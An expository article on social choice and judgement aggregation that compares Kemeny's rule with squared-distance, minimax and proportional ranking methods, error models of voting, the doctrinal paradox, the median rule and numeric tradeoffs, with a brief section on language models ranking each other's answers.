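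If the camps had 51 and 49 members, minimising the sum would still give the larger camp all ten pairs, while minimising the squares would give each camp five. If they had 99 members and one, minimising the squares would also return the majority's ranking, because the lone dissenter's 1% share of ten pairs rounds to zero. Minimising the maximum would still give the dissenter five pairs. The sum therefore fits a majoritarian ideal (and a utilitarian one, if every swap is an equal loss), the squares fit a proportional ideal, and the maximum fits the egalitarian ideal of making the worst-off person as well off as possible.

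Kemeny's rule follows the majority on each pair of alternatives, which can differ from following the larger camp. In one of Lederer and colleagues' simulations, 55% of the rankings were scattered around one central ranking and 45% around its reverse. When the smaller camp was much more united, Kemeny's rule returned that camp's central ranking, because the larger camp was so divided that it lost the head-to-head votes.

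### Mixing rankings in proportion

Lederer and colleagues' main example is a website that sorts hotels. A user asks for a ranking based 60% on price, 30% on reviews and 10% on location. Kemeny's rule returns the price ranking, because a ranking with more than half the weight always wins, so reviews and location have no effect on the result.

A test applied the squared rule to six hotels in New Haven whose price and review rankings disagreed on ten pairs. With 70% of the weight on price, the result matched the price ranking on seven of those pairs and the review ranking on three. Each shift of ten percentage points from price to reviews reversed one more pair, and the cheapest hotel, which also had the worst reviews, gradually sank from first place to last.

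Young and Levenglick rejected the squared rule because it can fail to elect a Condorcet winner, as it does in Profile 1. Lederer and colleagues think this rejection was too quick, and prove that the squared rule is the only one that meets four conditions. Two of these, neutrality and reinforcement, also appear in Young and Levenglick's theorem about Kemeny's rule. The third, continuity, requires that a large enough group can overrule any other. The fourth replaces Young and Levenglick's Condorcet condition and covers profiles with only two different rankings. The group ranking must keep the order of every pair on which the two rankings agree and divide the other pairs between them in proportion to the rankings' weights, rounded to whole pairs.

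The squares can be derived by assuming that the rule minimises a total penalty and that each voter's penalty depends only on their distance from the group ranking. Suppose five voters hold one ranking and a sixth voter is three swaps away. The sixth voter has a sixth of the weight and so deserves to get their way on half a pair out of the three in dispute. Rounding can go either way, so the five voters' ranking must tie with one that is a swap closer to the sixth voter. Moving to that ranking adds the penalty for a first swap for each of the five voters and removes the penalty for a third swap for the sixth, so a third swap must add five times as much penalty as a first. With three voters against one who is two swaps away, the same argument shows that a second swap adds three times as much as a first. If the first swap adds 1, a voter's penalties for one, two and three swaps are therefore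 1, 1 + 3 = 4 and 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, and so on, which are the squares.

The squared rule never returns a ranking if another is closer to some voters and no further from the rest. Voters also can't get a closer result by not voting, but they can get one by exaggerating their preferences. If three voters have the ballot abc and two have bac, the rule returns abc, with a total of 2 against 3 for bac. If one bac voter submits bca instead, the totals become 5 for abc and 4 for bac, so the rule returns that voter's true ranking, whereas Kemeny's rule would still return abc.

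### How much is a small group guaranteed?

With more than two rankings, the squared rule isn't reliably proportional, but Lederer and colleagues prove a limit on how far its result can be from a ranking with a share α of the weight. Let M be the number of pairs, which is also the greatest possible distance. Choosing that ranking would give a total weighted squared distance of at most (1 − α)M², since its supporters would be at distance 0. A result at distance d from it has a total of at least αd². The rule picks the lowest total, so d is at most M√((1 − α)/α). For a ranking with 80% of the weight, this is half of all pairs. For one with less than half of the weight, the limit is greater than M, so it doesn't exclude any result.

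Exact calculations for six options look better. The worst-case distance between a ranking and the rule's output falls roughly in a straight line as that ranking's weight grows, except at small weights. But the rule can still return the exact reverse of a ranking that holds about 17% of the weight.

Lederer (2025) gives a simpler example of failure in *Proportional Representation in Rank Aggregation*. Scaled to ten voters, the example has one ballot of abcde, three of aedcb, three of bedca and three of cdeba. The abcde voter makes up a tenth of the electorate and so deserves a ranking that agrees with them on one of the ten pairs. The squared rule returns edcba, which has a total squared distance of 202 and agrees with this voter on no pairs. The ranking edcab would agree with them on one pair, but its total is 204.

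Lederer's own method, the Proportional Sequential Borda rule, does guarantee each ranking its share of the pairs, rounded down. Every ranking starts with a budget equal to its share of the pairs. The method fills the group ranking from the top, each time choosing the option with the highest Borda score when rankings are weighted by their remaining budgets. It then deducts one unit for each option still to be placed below the chosen one, dividing the deduction among the rankings in proportion to how much they contributed to the chosen option's score.

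With the six abcde voters and the four edcba voters, the budgets are 6 and 4:

| Place | Option chosen | Cost | Who pays | Budgets left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 4 | Majority | 2 and 4 |
| 2 | e | 3 | Minority | 2 and 1 |
| 3 | b | 2 | Majority | 0 and 1 |
| 4 | d | 1 | Minority | 0 and 0 |
| 5 | c | 0 | Nobody | 0 and 0 |

The result, aebdc, agrees with the majority on six pairs and with the minority on four. The method guarantees that the result agrees with each ranking on at least that ranking's share of the pairs, rounded down. Each ranking starts with an allowance equal to its share. The guarantee holds because placing an option never uses more of a ranking's allowance than the number of pairs on which the placement agrees with that ranking, and the total left unused is always less than one pair.

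Counting pairs is a crude test of fairness, though. In another of Lederer's examples, six equally weighted rankings put a, b and c on top in the six possible orders, followed by d and then e. The test requires the outcome to agree with each ranking on at least one pair. The ranking deabc passes because everyone prefers d to e, even though everyone also prefers a, b and c to both. The sequential rule avoids this absurd result because nobody would pay for e in second place. It can still give too little weight to a group whose members have similar but not identical rankings, so Lederer also proposes a version with a more complicated payment scheme that protects such groups.

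In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) consider groups that must choose one formula and use it repeatedly, such as a charity that ranks possible recipients of donated food every week. Each person has their own weights for the recipients' features, and the usual method is to average the weights. If 60% of people have one set of weights and 40% have the exact opposite, the average always produces the majority's ranking.

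Baharav and colleagues instead treat each set of weights as a direction and choose the direction with the smallest sum of squared angles to them. In this example, that direction is 72° from the majority's and 108° from the minority's. If the features are spread symmetrically, the share of pairs on which two formulas disagree is proportional to the angle between them, so the majority gets its way on 60% of the pairs in the long run and the minority on 40%. They prove that, under the same assumption, this method always gives every group at least its share on average. No fixed formula can guarantee this within every batch of recipients, although the shortfall shrinks quickly as batches get larger.

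### Does it make a difference in practice?

Lederer and colleagues ranked 25 cities, giving 40% of the weight to income per person and 30% each to air quality and sunshine. Kemeny's rule produced the same top five as income alone, in the same order, even though income had less than half the weight. Those five included Zurich and Dublin, which are among the five least sunny cities on the list. The squared rule put those two in tenth and eleventh place and moved Toronto and Dubai into the top five.

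They also looked for the group of voters that was worst off on average under each rule. In simulations with 50 voters and eight options, the squared rule usually treated the worst-off group better when that group contained less than about 80% of the voters. For larger groups, Kemeny's rule was slightly better.

These gains depend on people disagreeing. On real data about breakfast foods and countries, the two rules gave similar rankings. Similarly, Baharav and colleagues found that people's weights in three real datasets were so alike that every method they tried was proportional. The methods differed only when the researchers selected subsets of people who disagreed more, and Lederer's sequential rule then did best.

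### Electing a committee by the maximum

Brams, Kilgour and Sanver (2007) use the maximum distance to elect committees in *A minimax procedure for electing committees*. Voters approve of as many candidates as they like. The distance between a ballot and a committee is the number of candidates the voter approves of who aren't on the committee, plus the number of members the voter doesn't approve of. Minimising the sum of these distances elects everyone with majority approval or, if the number of seats is fixed, the candidates with the most votes. The minimax procedure instead minimises the largest distance, after weighting the ballots.

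Brams and colleagues tested it on the ballots of a 2003 election in which 161 members of the Game Theory Society chose 12 council members from 24 candidates. Support ranged from 110 votes to 31, and a candidate needed 69 to be elected. The table numbers the candidates from most to least popular:

| Council | Usual count | Minimax |
|---|---|---|
| 12 seats | 1–12 | 1–6, 8, 9, 13–15, 24 |
| Any size | 1–5 | 1–4, 9, 11, 13, 15 |

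Minimax would have replaced four of the 12 winners, and one of the replacements was the least popular candidate. With no fixed size, it would have left out the fifth candidate, who had majority approval, and elected four who didn't. Brams and colleagues consider the minimax council arguably more representative, because it leaves no voters "out in the cold". But they don't report how much closer it would have been to the most distant voters, so it is hard to judge whether the gain justified passing over more popular candidates.

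### Can one extreme voter steer the result?

Electowiki's *Minimax approval* illustrates the main objection to minimising the maximum distance. A hundred voters approve of A, B and C, another hundred approve of D, E and F, and one approves of G, H and I. If there are six seats and all ballots have the same weight, minimax elects two candidates from each set, so the single voter gets as many seats as each group of a hundred.

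Brams and colleagues weight the ballots to try to prevent this. A ballot's weight is the number of voters who cast it divided by its total distance from all the ballots cast. In Electowiki's example, each large group's ballot gets 198 times the weight of the single voter's, so the six seats go to A, B, C, D, E and F.

This works because each group's members voted identically. In the Game Theory Society election, only two of the 161 ballots were the same, and in such an electorate an outlier can have almost as much weight as anyone else. In an example from Brams and colleagues' own paper, ten voters each approve of three out of five candidates, in all ten possible combinations, and an eleventh approves of nobody. Six of the eleven approve of each candidate, so the usual count elects all five. Minimax elects nobody, as the eleventh voter wanted, because that ballot has nine tenths of the weight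 of any other. But the other ten lose little, since each disagrees with the result on three candidates instead of two, while the eleventh would otherwise have disagreed on all five. Still, Brams and colleagues concede that it may be better to satisfy the large majority than to appease one isolated voter.

They also argue that a single outlier is unlikely to matter in a large election. One Game Theory Society member approved of all 24 candidates, and removing that ballot didn't change the minimax result. For the 12-seat council, this is weak evidence, because a ballot that approves of everybody is at distance 12 from every possible council and so couldn't have favoured any of them. A ballot approving only of 12 unpopular candidates would have been a better test.

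Squaring the distances is a safer way to keep minorities from being ignored. In the example with two opposite rankings, a camp of 40 among a hundred voters gets its preferred order on four of the ten pairs, but a lone dissenter doesn't change the result.

### What if nobody wants the compromise?

A group ranking that lies between two camps may match no voter's ranking. Kemeny's rule can produce such a ranking too. If three voters submit the ballots bacd, acbd and abdc, the rule returns abcd, which nobody submitted. That seems harmless, because abcd is only one swap from each ballot and agrees with the majority on every pair.

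It is more worrying when the camps are far apart. In the example with six abcde voters and four edcba voters, 20 different rankings are four swaps from the majority's ranking, and the squared rule ties them all. They include eabcd, which puts the minority's favourite first, and bcdea, which puts the majority's favourite last. In 14 of the 20, the top option is b, c or d, which no voter ranks first.

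Whether this matters depends on how the group will use the ranking. Lederer and colleagues suggest the squared rule for a hiring committee that doesn't know which candidates will accept an offer, and a mixed list also makes sense if a department will hire several people over the years. If there is only one post and the first choice is sure to accept, the minority gains little from winning four pairs, since all four may be among the options below the winner. The sequential rule's aebdc seems a better compromise when there are two posts, because each camp gets its favourite.

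## Does it matter whether disagreement is error or a difference of values?

So far the voters have disagreed because they want different things, but Condorcet thought voters disagree because some of them are wrong. In his view, the options have a correct order, from best to worst for society, and each ballot is one person's fallible attempt to find it. This is the natural way to think about nine people who look at three jars and rank them by how many beans they contain.

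If disagreement is error, that supports majority rule when there are two options. Suppose nine people guess which of two jars is fuller. If each has a 60% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 73% of the time. With 101 people, it is right about 98% of the time.

With three or more options, Condorcet wrote so ambiguously that it was hard to extract a definite rule from his text. Shah presents the reading that H. Peyton Young gave it. There is a true ranking r, and the chance that a voter submits the ballot v falls by a constant factor φ, between 0 and 1, with each swap between v and r:

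Pr(v | r) = φ^d(v, r) / Z

Here d is the swap distance, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the Mallows model, which C. L. Mallows published in 1957. If φ is ½ and the true ranking is abc, the ballot abc has probability 8/21, acb and bac have 4/21 each, bca and cab have 2/21 each, and cba has 1/21.

If the voters err independently, the chance of a profile is the product of the chances of its ballots. With n voters, this product is φ^K(r) / Zⁿ, where K(r) is the total swap distance from r to the ballots. Z is the same for every r, because every ranking has the same number of other rankings at each distance. Since φ is less than 1, the ranking with the smallest total distance, which is Kemeny's, makes the ballots most likely.

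For Profile 2 (four abc voters, three bca voters, two cab voters), the last column gives each ranking's probability if φ is ½ and all six rankings were equally likely before the vote:

| Ranking | Total distance | Chance of these ballots, relative to abc | Probability of being true |
|---|---|---|---|
| abc | 10 | 1 | 68% |
| bca | 12 | 1/4 | 17% |
| bac | 13 | 1/8 | 8% |
| cab | 14 | 1/16 | 4% |
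| acb | 15 | 1/32 | 2% |
| cba | 17 | 1/128 | 1% |

The majority cycle is no longer a paradox, because nine fallible voters can easily produce one by accident. A different φ would change the probabilities but not their order. If φ is 0.9, so that voters are barely better than guessing, abc is still the most likely ranking, but its probability is only 23%.

We can also describe φ by how often voters get a single pair right. Suppose a voter judges each pair separately, is right with probability p, and starts again if the judgements form a cycle. This gives the Mallows model with φ = (1 − p)/p, so φ = ½ when p = ⅔.

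### The most likely winner

Condorcet also thought that an option that wins a majority against every other option is most likely to be the best. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, shows that this isn't strictly true, and that Borda's rule sometimes gives a better estimate of the best option.

Profile 1 (three abc voters, two bca voters) is an example. The most likely ranking is abc, with a total distance of 4. But to find the probability that a is best, we have to add up the probabilities of both rankings with a on top, and the other one, acb, has a total of 9. The two rankings with b on top have totals of 5 and 6. Neither is as close as abc, but together they can be more probable than abc and acb:

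| φ | a is best | b is best | c is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57% | 42% | 1% |
| 0.8 | 41% | 44% | 15% |

The switch happens when φ is about 0.68, meaning voters get a pair right about 59% of the time. With more accurate voters, the single closest ranking outweighs the rest, so its top option is the best bet. When voters are close to guessing, all the rankings are almost equally probable, and the best bet is the option with the lowest average total distance across the rankings that put it on top. In Profile 1 these averages are 6.5 for a, 5.5 for b and 10.5 for c. Each extra Borda point lowers an option's average by one, so the Borda winner has the lowest average.

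If a group is looking for a fact, the choice between Borda and Condorcet in Profile 1 therefore depends on how accurate the voters are, which the group could test on similar questions with known answers.

### Which rules are estimates of a truth?

Other error models make other rules the best estimate. Conitzer and Sandholm (2012), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, asked which common rules pick the most likely truth under some model of independent errors. All scoring rules do. Copeland's rule, maximin and Bucklin's rule don't. (Bucklin's rule counts first places, then first and second places together, and so on, until some option has a majority.)

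For a scoring rule, suppose the probability of a ballot doubles with each point it gives to the truly best option. The probability of the whole profile then doubles with each point in that option's total, so the option with the most points is the most likely to be best. In Profile 1, b has 7 Borda points and a has 6, so b is twice as likely as a to be best.

This model makes the odd assumption that voters have some ability to spot the best option but none to tell the second best from the worst. Once we know where the best option is on a ballot, every order of the others is equally likely. Elkind and colleagues find the model behind Kemeny's rule "extremely natural", but see no simple interpretation of the models that Conitzer and Sandholm used for scoring rules.

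Copeland's rule and maximin fail because they violate reinforcement, which requires that an option chosen by two separate electorates also be chosen when they are merged. If the two electorates err independently, the probability of all their ballots, given that a particular option is best, is the product of the probabilities for each electorate. An option that is most likely to be best according to both sets of ballots must therefore also be most likely according to the combined set. No rule that always elects the Condorcet winner and treats all voters equally and all options equally can satisfy reinforcement when choosing a winner. Kemeny's rule is an exception only because it estimates a whole ranking, and its rankings satisfy reinforcement.

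Elkind and colleagues also compare these error models with distance rationalisation. Any distance d between ballots gives an error model in which the chance of a ballot is proportional to e^(−d). Not every error model gives a distance, because a distance has to be the same in both directions, and people might mistake abc for bca more often than the reverse. Of the four rules that Elkind and colleagues examine (Kemeny's, plurality, Borda's and single transferable vote), only Kemeny's can be described both ways using the same function. Borda's rule also minimises swaps, but the ballots in its consensus need only share a first choice, so there is no single ranking that all the voters are trying to report.

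### If the error model is wrong

Nobody knows exactly how voters err, but some rules can recover the true ranking in a large electorate without an exact model of the errors. If voters err independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong about every pair, the majorities will almost certainly match the true ranking. Any rule that follows the majorities when they are consistent will then return that ranking. Kemeny's rule does this, and so does Copeland's, although Copeland's rule isn't the best estimate under any model.

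Borda's rule doesn't have this guarantee. Suppose the truth is abc, and each voter has a 60% chance of submitting abc and a 40% chance of submitting bca. Voters are then right about each pair at least 60% of the time. But a large electorate will have roughly the proportions of Profile 1, so Borda's rule will elect b, and adding voters makes this mistake more likely.

Research on comparing two items at a time also supports using weak assumptions. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (Berker, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) cites work on methods that assume an underlying order but no formula for the errors. These methods do much better than methods that use the usual formulas when those formulas are wrong, and almost as well when they are right.

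Independence among voters is harder to do without. If a hundred voters all get their information from the same newspaper, their agreement is weak evidence, closer in weight to one vote than to a hundred.

### Language models as voters

In *LLMs Judge Themselves*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested several rules against an outside ranking. Six language models, released by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, answered the same questions, and each then ranked all six anonymous answers, including its own. The researchers merged the six rankings for each question and compared the result with Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of answers.

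The table gives average correlations with the leaderboard on one set of general questions. A correlation of 1 means the same ranking as the leaderboard, and −1 means the reverse. Pearson and Kendall are two measures of correlation, and Kendall's is based on how many pairs are in the same order.

| Method | Pearson | Kendall |
|---|---|---|
| Kemeny | 0.367 | 0.362 |
| Copeland | 0.342 | 0.322 |
| Dodgson | 0.313 | 0.370 |
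| Borda | 0.302 | 0.348 |
| Best single model | 0.313 | 0.291 |
| Single transferable vote | −0.151 | −0.237 |

Gao and colleagues conclude that Kemeny's rule is the most effective. It has the highest average Pearson correlation of any rule on six of the seven established test sets they used, but the lead is small. On Kendall's measure, Dodgson's rule is slightly ahead here, by less than a tenth of a pair out of 15. The researchers also tested what they call Kendall aggregation, which has the same aim as Kemeny's rule when all the rankings are complete. Its Pearson score of 0.345 differs from that of Kemeny's rule by almost as much as Copeland's does, even though Kendall aggregation and Kemeny's rule should be nearly the same.

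The leaderboard is also an imperfect answer key. It ranks the models overall, but each merged ranking covers answers to a single question, and a weaker model can give the best answer to some questions. The leaderboard records what people preferred, which for creative writing may not be a fact about quality.

The experiment gives better evidence that merging rankings can cancel individual bias. One model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, ranked itself 3.0 on average, while the other five ranked it 3.9. Under Kemeny's rule, its average rank was 4.0 whether or not the models' rankings of themselves were counted. Merging wouldn't cancel a bias that most of the models shared, and three of the six were versions of GPT-4o.

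### Choosing the rule that gives the steadiest result

Often there is no correct ranking to compare a rule's result with. For these cases, Berker and colleagues propose choosing the rule whose result depends least on who happened to vote. They split the voters at random into two groups, apply each candidate rule to both, and count the pairs of alternatives on which the two results disagree, with a tie counting as half a disagreement. They repeat this for many splits and choose the rule with the fewest disagreements on average.

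In one of their examples, equal numbers of voters have the ballots abc, acb and bca. Plurality ranks c last in almost every split, because nobody puts it first. Veto ranks options by how few last places they have. Each option is last on a third of the ballots, so veto's order in each half depends on how the ballots happen to be split. The expected disagreement between the halves is at most 1.31 pairs for plurality and at least 1.5 for veto, with at least six voters.

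Berker and colleagues tested whether steadier rules are also more accurate by simulating elections in which 100 voters each ranked 10 of 100 items. When the voters' errors followed the Mallows model, Kemeny's rule was both the steadiest and the most accurate. When the errors followed another common model, the rule designed for that model was the steadiest and most accurate.

The results were different on real data. Applicants for observing time on a large radio telescope in Chile each rank ten of the other applicants' proposals. In two rounds with more than 1,600 proposals each, Borda's rule gave clearly more consistent rankings across the two halves of the data than Kemeny's did. That may be partly because the computer had only 15 minutes per split to search for the closest ranking. In 21 of 25 American local elections, at least one rule gave the same ranking in both halves on every split,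 but it wasn't always the same rule.

A steady rule can still be wrong. A rule that ignores the ballots is perfectly steady, which is why Berker and colleagues consider only rules that treat all voters alike and all options alike. Even among these, the test can't settle the dispute over Profile 1, because in a large electorate with the same proportions, Borda's rule would almost always return bac in both halves and Kemeny's rule would almost always return abc in both. Choosing the rule after seeing the ballots also means that extra support for an option can lower its rank by changing which rule is steadiest.

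### When nobody is mistaken

Suppose the nine voters in Profile 2 are ranking ice cream flavours instead of jars of beans. The formula still gives abc a 68% probability of being the correct ranking, but there is no correct ranking of flavours, and a voter who prefers c has not made a mistake.

In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) object to training methods that treat people's judgements of AI answers as noisy reports of one truth. They argue that people can legitimately disagree because they have different values, and that conditions like Arrow's may then be a better guide than likelihood. The objection seems right to the extent that the disagreement is about values, because without a truth to estimate, the statistical argument gives no reason to choose Kemeny's rule.

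The ballots sometimes show that the error model doesn't fit. In the previous section's example, six people submitted the ranking abcde and four submitted its reverse. If φ is ½, the Mallows model makes abcde about a million times as likely to be true as edcba. But under the same model, a voter would submit the exact reverse of the truth only about once in 9,800 ballots, so four out of ten is hardly believable. The two camps probably have different values, or the members of one camp share a mistake, and we can't tell which from the ballots. A statistician could fit a model with two central rankings, one for each camp, but the group would still have to decide how much weight to give each.

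Kemeny's ranking can still be defended as a compromise. In Profile 2, the ranking abc matches 17 of the nine voters' 27 pairwise preferences, and no other ranking matches more than 15. Young (1995) points out in *Optimal Voting Rules* that Condorcet's approach leads to a rule that also follows from variations of Arrow's conditions, so someone who rejects the idea of a correct ranking can accept the rule for other reasons.

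A critic can reply that calling the result the closest compromise only restates the choice of distance, since counting the preferences a ranking respects is equivalent to counting swaps. Someone who squares the distances, or who cares only about first choices, may find a different ranking closest and call it a compromise just as sincerely.

This reply is largely correct. When there is a correct ranking, independent errors are a reason to add up the distances, and evidence about how people err is a reason to prefer one distance to another. If people often confuse the options at the bottom of a ranking but rarely those at the top, swaps at the bottom should count for less. When people differ in values, no such evidence can show that a group should add distances rather than square them. Kemeny's conditions narrow the choice of distance, but a group needs its own reasons to accept them, such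 as how much it wants to protect minorities.

Many real disagreements involve both error and a difference of values. Members of a hospital committee may rank three treatments differently because they disagree about how many patients each would save, and also about how much a severe side effect matters. Merging their rankings treats both disagreements alike. The committee would do better to estimate the survival rates first, since members can be wrong about those, and then vote on how to weigh them against the side effects.

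## Does the method work for linked judgements and for numbers?

A committee that votes on several questions separately may end up with answers that contradict one another. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable exactly when there was a valid contract (p) and the defendant breached it (q), that is, when "p and q" is true.

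| | p: valid contract | q: breach | p and q: liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Every judge's answers are consistent, but the majority's aren't. The defendant loses if the court votes on the two premises and draws the conclusion from the results, but wins if it votes only on liability. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. Mongin (2018) notes in *Judgment Aggregation* that the paradox casts doubt on the belief that a panel is wiser than a single judge, for whom the two methods always agree.

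The philosopher Philip Pettit renamed the problem the discursive dilemma, because it can affect any group that reasons from premises to a conclusion. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, give the example of three employees who own their company and are considering giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to buy it only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee doubts a different one of these claims, so all three oppose the purchase, yet a 2–1 majority accepts each claim. The dilemma can also build up over time, as when a party votes in January to cut taxes, in June to spend more on defence, and in September against cutting anything else.

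### List and Pettit's theorem

List and Pettit prove that the trouble isn't specific to majority voting. They assume at least two people and an agenda that includes p, q, "p and q" and its negation. Everybody's answers are complete, consistent and include whatever follows from them. No method always gives the group answers of the same quality while meeting three conditions:

- Universal domain: the method accepts every combination of such answers.
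- Anonymity: it treats everyone alike.
- Systematicity: the group's answer on a proposition depends only on who accepts that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

The example of the three judges shows why. Under anonymity and systematicity, whether the group accepts a proposition depends only on how many people accept it. Two judges accept p, two accept q, and two accept "not both p and q". If two votes are enough, the group accepts all three propositions, which contradict one another. If two votes aren't enough, the group doesn't accept "not both", so it must accept "p and q", and therefore p, even though p has only two votes and so can't be accepted.

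We can extend the proof to larger odd groups by adding judges in pairs, one who says yes to all three questions and one who says no to all three. In an even-sized group, half the members might accept both p and q while the other half reject both. Then "p and q" and its negation have equal support, so the group must accept both of these statements or neither.

The theorem resembles Arrow's because a ranking is also a set of linked yes-or-no answers. In Profile 2 (four abc voters, three bca voters, two cab voters), majorities say that a ranks above b and b above c, but deny that a ranks above c. Systematicity includes Arrow's independence condition and also requires the group to treat every pair the same way.

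*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2004) shows that neither Arrow's theorem nor List and Pettit's own is a simple consequence of the other. List and Pettit's theorem assumes anonymity and systematicity, which are stronger than Arrow's corresponding conditions, but it doesn't need the Pareto condition. *Judgment Aggregation* describes how Franz Dietrich and Christian List later derived Arrow's theorem as an application of the theory of linked judgements.

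Majority voting still gives consistent answers if an odd number of people can stand in a line so that, on every proposition, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. The group's answers are then those of the person in the middle, as with single-peaked preferences. The three judges can't form such a line, because whoever stands in the middle disagrees with both neighbours on some question.

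A group can also give up systematicity by voting only on the premises and deducing the rest. This guarantees consistency, but the employees would then buy a device that none of them wants to buy.

### The closest consistent answers

Distance minimisation gives up systematicity in another way. It lists the consistent sets of answers, counts how many answers each judge would have to change to reach each set, and picks the set with the smallest total. For the three judges, the totals are:

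| Answers on p, q, "p and q" | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| yes, no, no | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| no, yes, no | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| no, no, no | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The majority answers would have a total of 3, but they aren't on the list because they are inconsistent. The judges' own sets of answers tie for first place, so the method ensures a consistent result but doesn't settle whether the defendant is liable.

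A larger court can avoid the tie. Suppose four judges answer like Judge 1, three like Judge 2 and two like Judge 3. The majorities are 7–2 for a valid contract, 6–3 for a breach and 5–4 against liability. The total distances are now 10 for yes-yes-yes, 12 for yes-no-no, 14 for no-yes-no and 17 for no-no-no, so the court finds the defendant liable. As in Profile 2, the method overrides the weakest of the three conflicting majorities.

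The idea came partly from computer science, where belief merging combines conflicting databases into a single consistent one. The user specifies which combinations are impossible, and the method looks for the possible one closest to the originals. Pigozzi (2006), in *Belief Merging and the Discursive Dilemma*, applied this to groups of people. If the result must obey the rule linking premises and conclusion, the method cannot select a contradictory verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* says that such borrowing led to a wider class of distance-based procedures.

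In 2009 Michael Miller and Daniel Osherson described a family of these procedures, including the method in the table. Another finds the consistent set of answers nearest to the majority's. It again gives a three-way tie for the three judges. It also ties for the nine judges, because it ignores the sizes of the majorities.

A third procedure in the family works more like Dodgson's rule. It makes the fewest changes to the judges' answers that stop the majorities from conflicting, while keeping each judge consistent. If Judge 3 denies the breach as well as the contract, the majority answers become yes-no-no. If Judge 2 instead denies both, they become no-yes-no. Each of these results takes one change, but a majority for liability takes two, because a judge who changes the conclusion also has to change a premise. So the defendant isn't liable, although the procedure still doesn't settle which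 premise failed.

### What singles out the median rule

*The median rule in judgement aggregation* (Nehring and Pivato, 2018) studies the method in the table, which it calls the median rule. Equivalently, the rule picks the consistent set whose answers have the most votes in total. When each question is which of two options ranks higher, the number of answers to change is the swap distance, so Kemeny's rule is a special case.

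The median rule also covers problems that don't look like logic, such as electing a university committee with a minimum number of seats for each discipline. Whether to elect each candidate is a yes-or-no question, and a committee that breaks the quotas counts as inconsistent. The rule fills each quota with that discipline's most popular candidates, then gives the remaining seats to the most popular candidates left.

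According to *The Condorcet set*, someone who treats independence as non-negotiable can conclude from inconsistent majorities that majority rule makes no sense. Nehring and Pivato instead ask which consistent answers best respect the majorities. In *Majority rule in the absence of a majority* (2019), they propose that smaller majorities should give way to larger ones. They compare consistent sets of answers by counting, for each majority size, how many majorities of that size or larger each set agrees with. The group shouldn't choose a set if another never has a lower count and sometimes has a higher one.

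With nine judges, this test is enough. Yes-yes-yes agrees with majorities of seven and six, yes-no-no with majorities of seven and five, and no-yes-no with majorities of six and five. But the test can't compare a set that agrees with one huge majority with a set that agrees with two narrow ones.

Their theorem therefore uses a stronger version, in which the results must also pass the test when several problems of the same kind are treated as one large problem. With continuity, which keeps a tiny group from overturning the result of a vastly larger one, this leaves only rules that add up a value for each majority. Such a rule could still give a 90% majority much more weight than its share of votes. Reinforcement excludes this and leaves only the median rule, if people's answers can vary enough.

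Nehring and Pivato find reinforcement easier to defend when a group is seeking a compromise than when it is seeking the truth. Suppose one half of a group is unanimous on a question, the other half is almost evenly split, and both halves reach the same overall result. The whole group then has a clear but not unanimous majority. This is different evidence from what either half had, so it might support a different conclusion.

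They also point out that ties under the median rule are exceptional, but with two premises and three or five judges, the rule ties whenever the dilemma arises. With three judges, the dilemma arises only if they answer as in the example. With five, if one judge accepts both premises, two accept only the first and two accept only the second, both tied results clear the defendant.

### Who divides up the questions?

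The main objection to counting answers is that whoever divides the case into questions can change the result, even if every judge's opinion stays the same. If the court's form also asks whether the defendant owes damages, which is true exactly when the defendant is liable, a disagreement about liability counts twice. In the three-judge case, finding the defendant liable then has a total of 6 and the best alternatives have 5, so the defendant wins. If the form instead asks about each premise twice in different words, finding the defendant liable has a total of 6 and the best alternatives have 7, so the defendant loses.

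Nehring and Pivato's reply is to give questions different weights. If each premise has a weight of 1 and the conclusion a weight of w, the totals for the three judges are

- 2 + 2w for yes-yes-yes
- 3 + w for yes-no-no and for no-yes-no
- 4 + w for no-no-no.

The defendant is liable if w is less than 1 and not liable if w is more than 1. Asking the same question twice makes no difference if the two versions split its weight. Nehring and Pivato think equal weights suit rankings, where every pair has the same role, but would be "quite arbitrary" for premises and conclusions. Their theorem extends to weighted questions only under further conditions.

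Other methods have the same weakness. List and Pettit note that when a group gives priority to some propositions, the result depends on which ones it chooses. But this doesn't answer the objection, since all these methods might depend too much on the agenda.

Weights handle exact duplicates well. When questions only partly overlap, neither logic nor the votes determine the right weights, so the group needs another basis for choosing them. A court can justify putting more weight on the premises by its duty to give reasons. An employee-owned company may put more weight on whether its employees want the device. In either case, the group should settle the weights before anybody knows how the members will answer.

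### Adding up harms

Sometimes the linked answers are numbers. Conitzer, Freeman and colleagues (2016), in *Rules for Choosing Societal Tradeoffs*, consider how a society might compare the harm done by different activities. Suppose three people say how many gallons of petrol are as bad as clearing one square metre of forest, how many bags of landfill waste are as bad as one gallon of petrol, and how many bags are as bad as the square metre of forest:

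| | Forest in gallons of petrol | Petrol in bags of waste | Forest in bags of waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| Bob | 300 | 1 | 300 |
| Cleo | 200 | 3 | 600 |
| Median | 200 | 2 | 300 |

The median is an attractive choice for a single number when preferences are single-peaked. Here each person's answers are consistent, since the first number times the second equals the third, but the medians are 200, 2 and 300, and 200 × 2 is 400. A government that used these medians would get a different price for the same forest depending on whether it counted in petrol or in waste.

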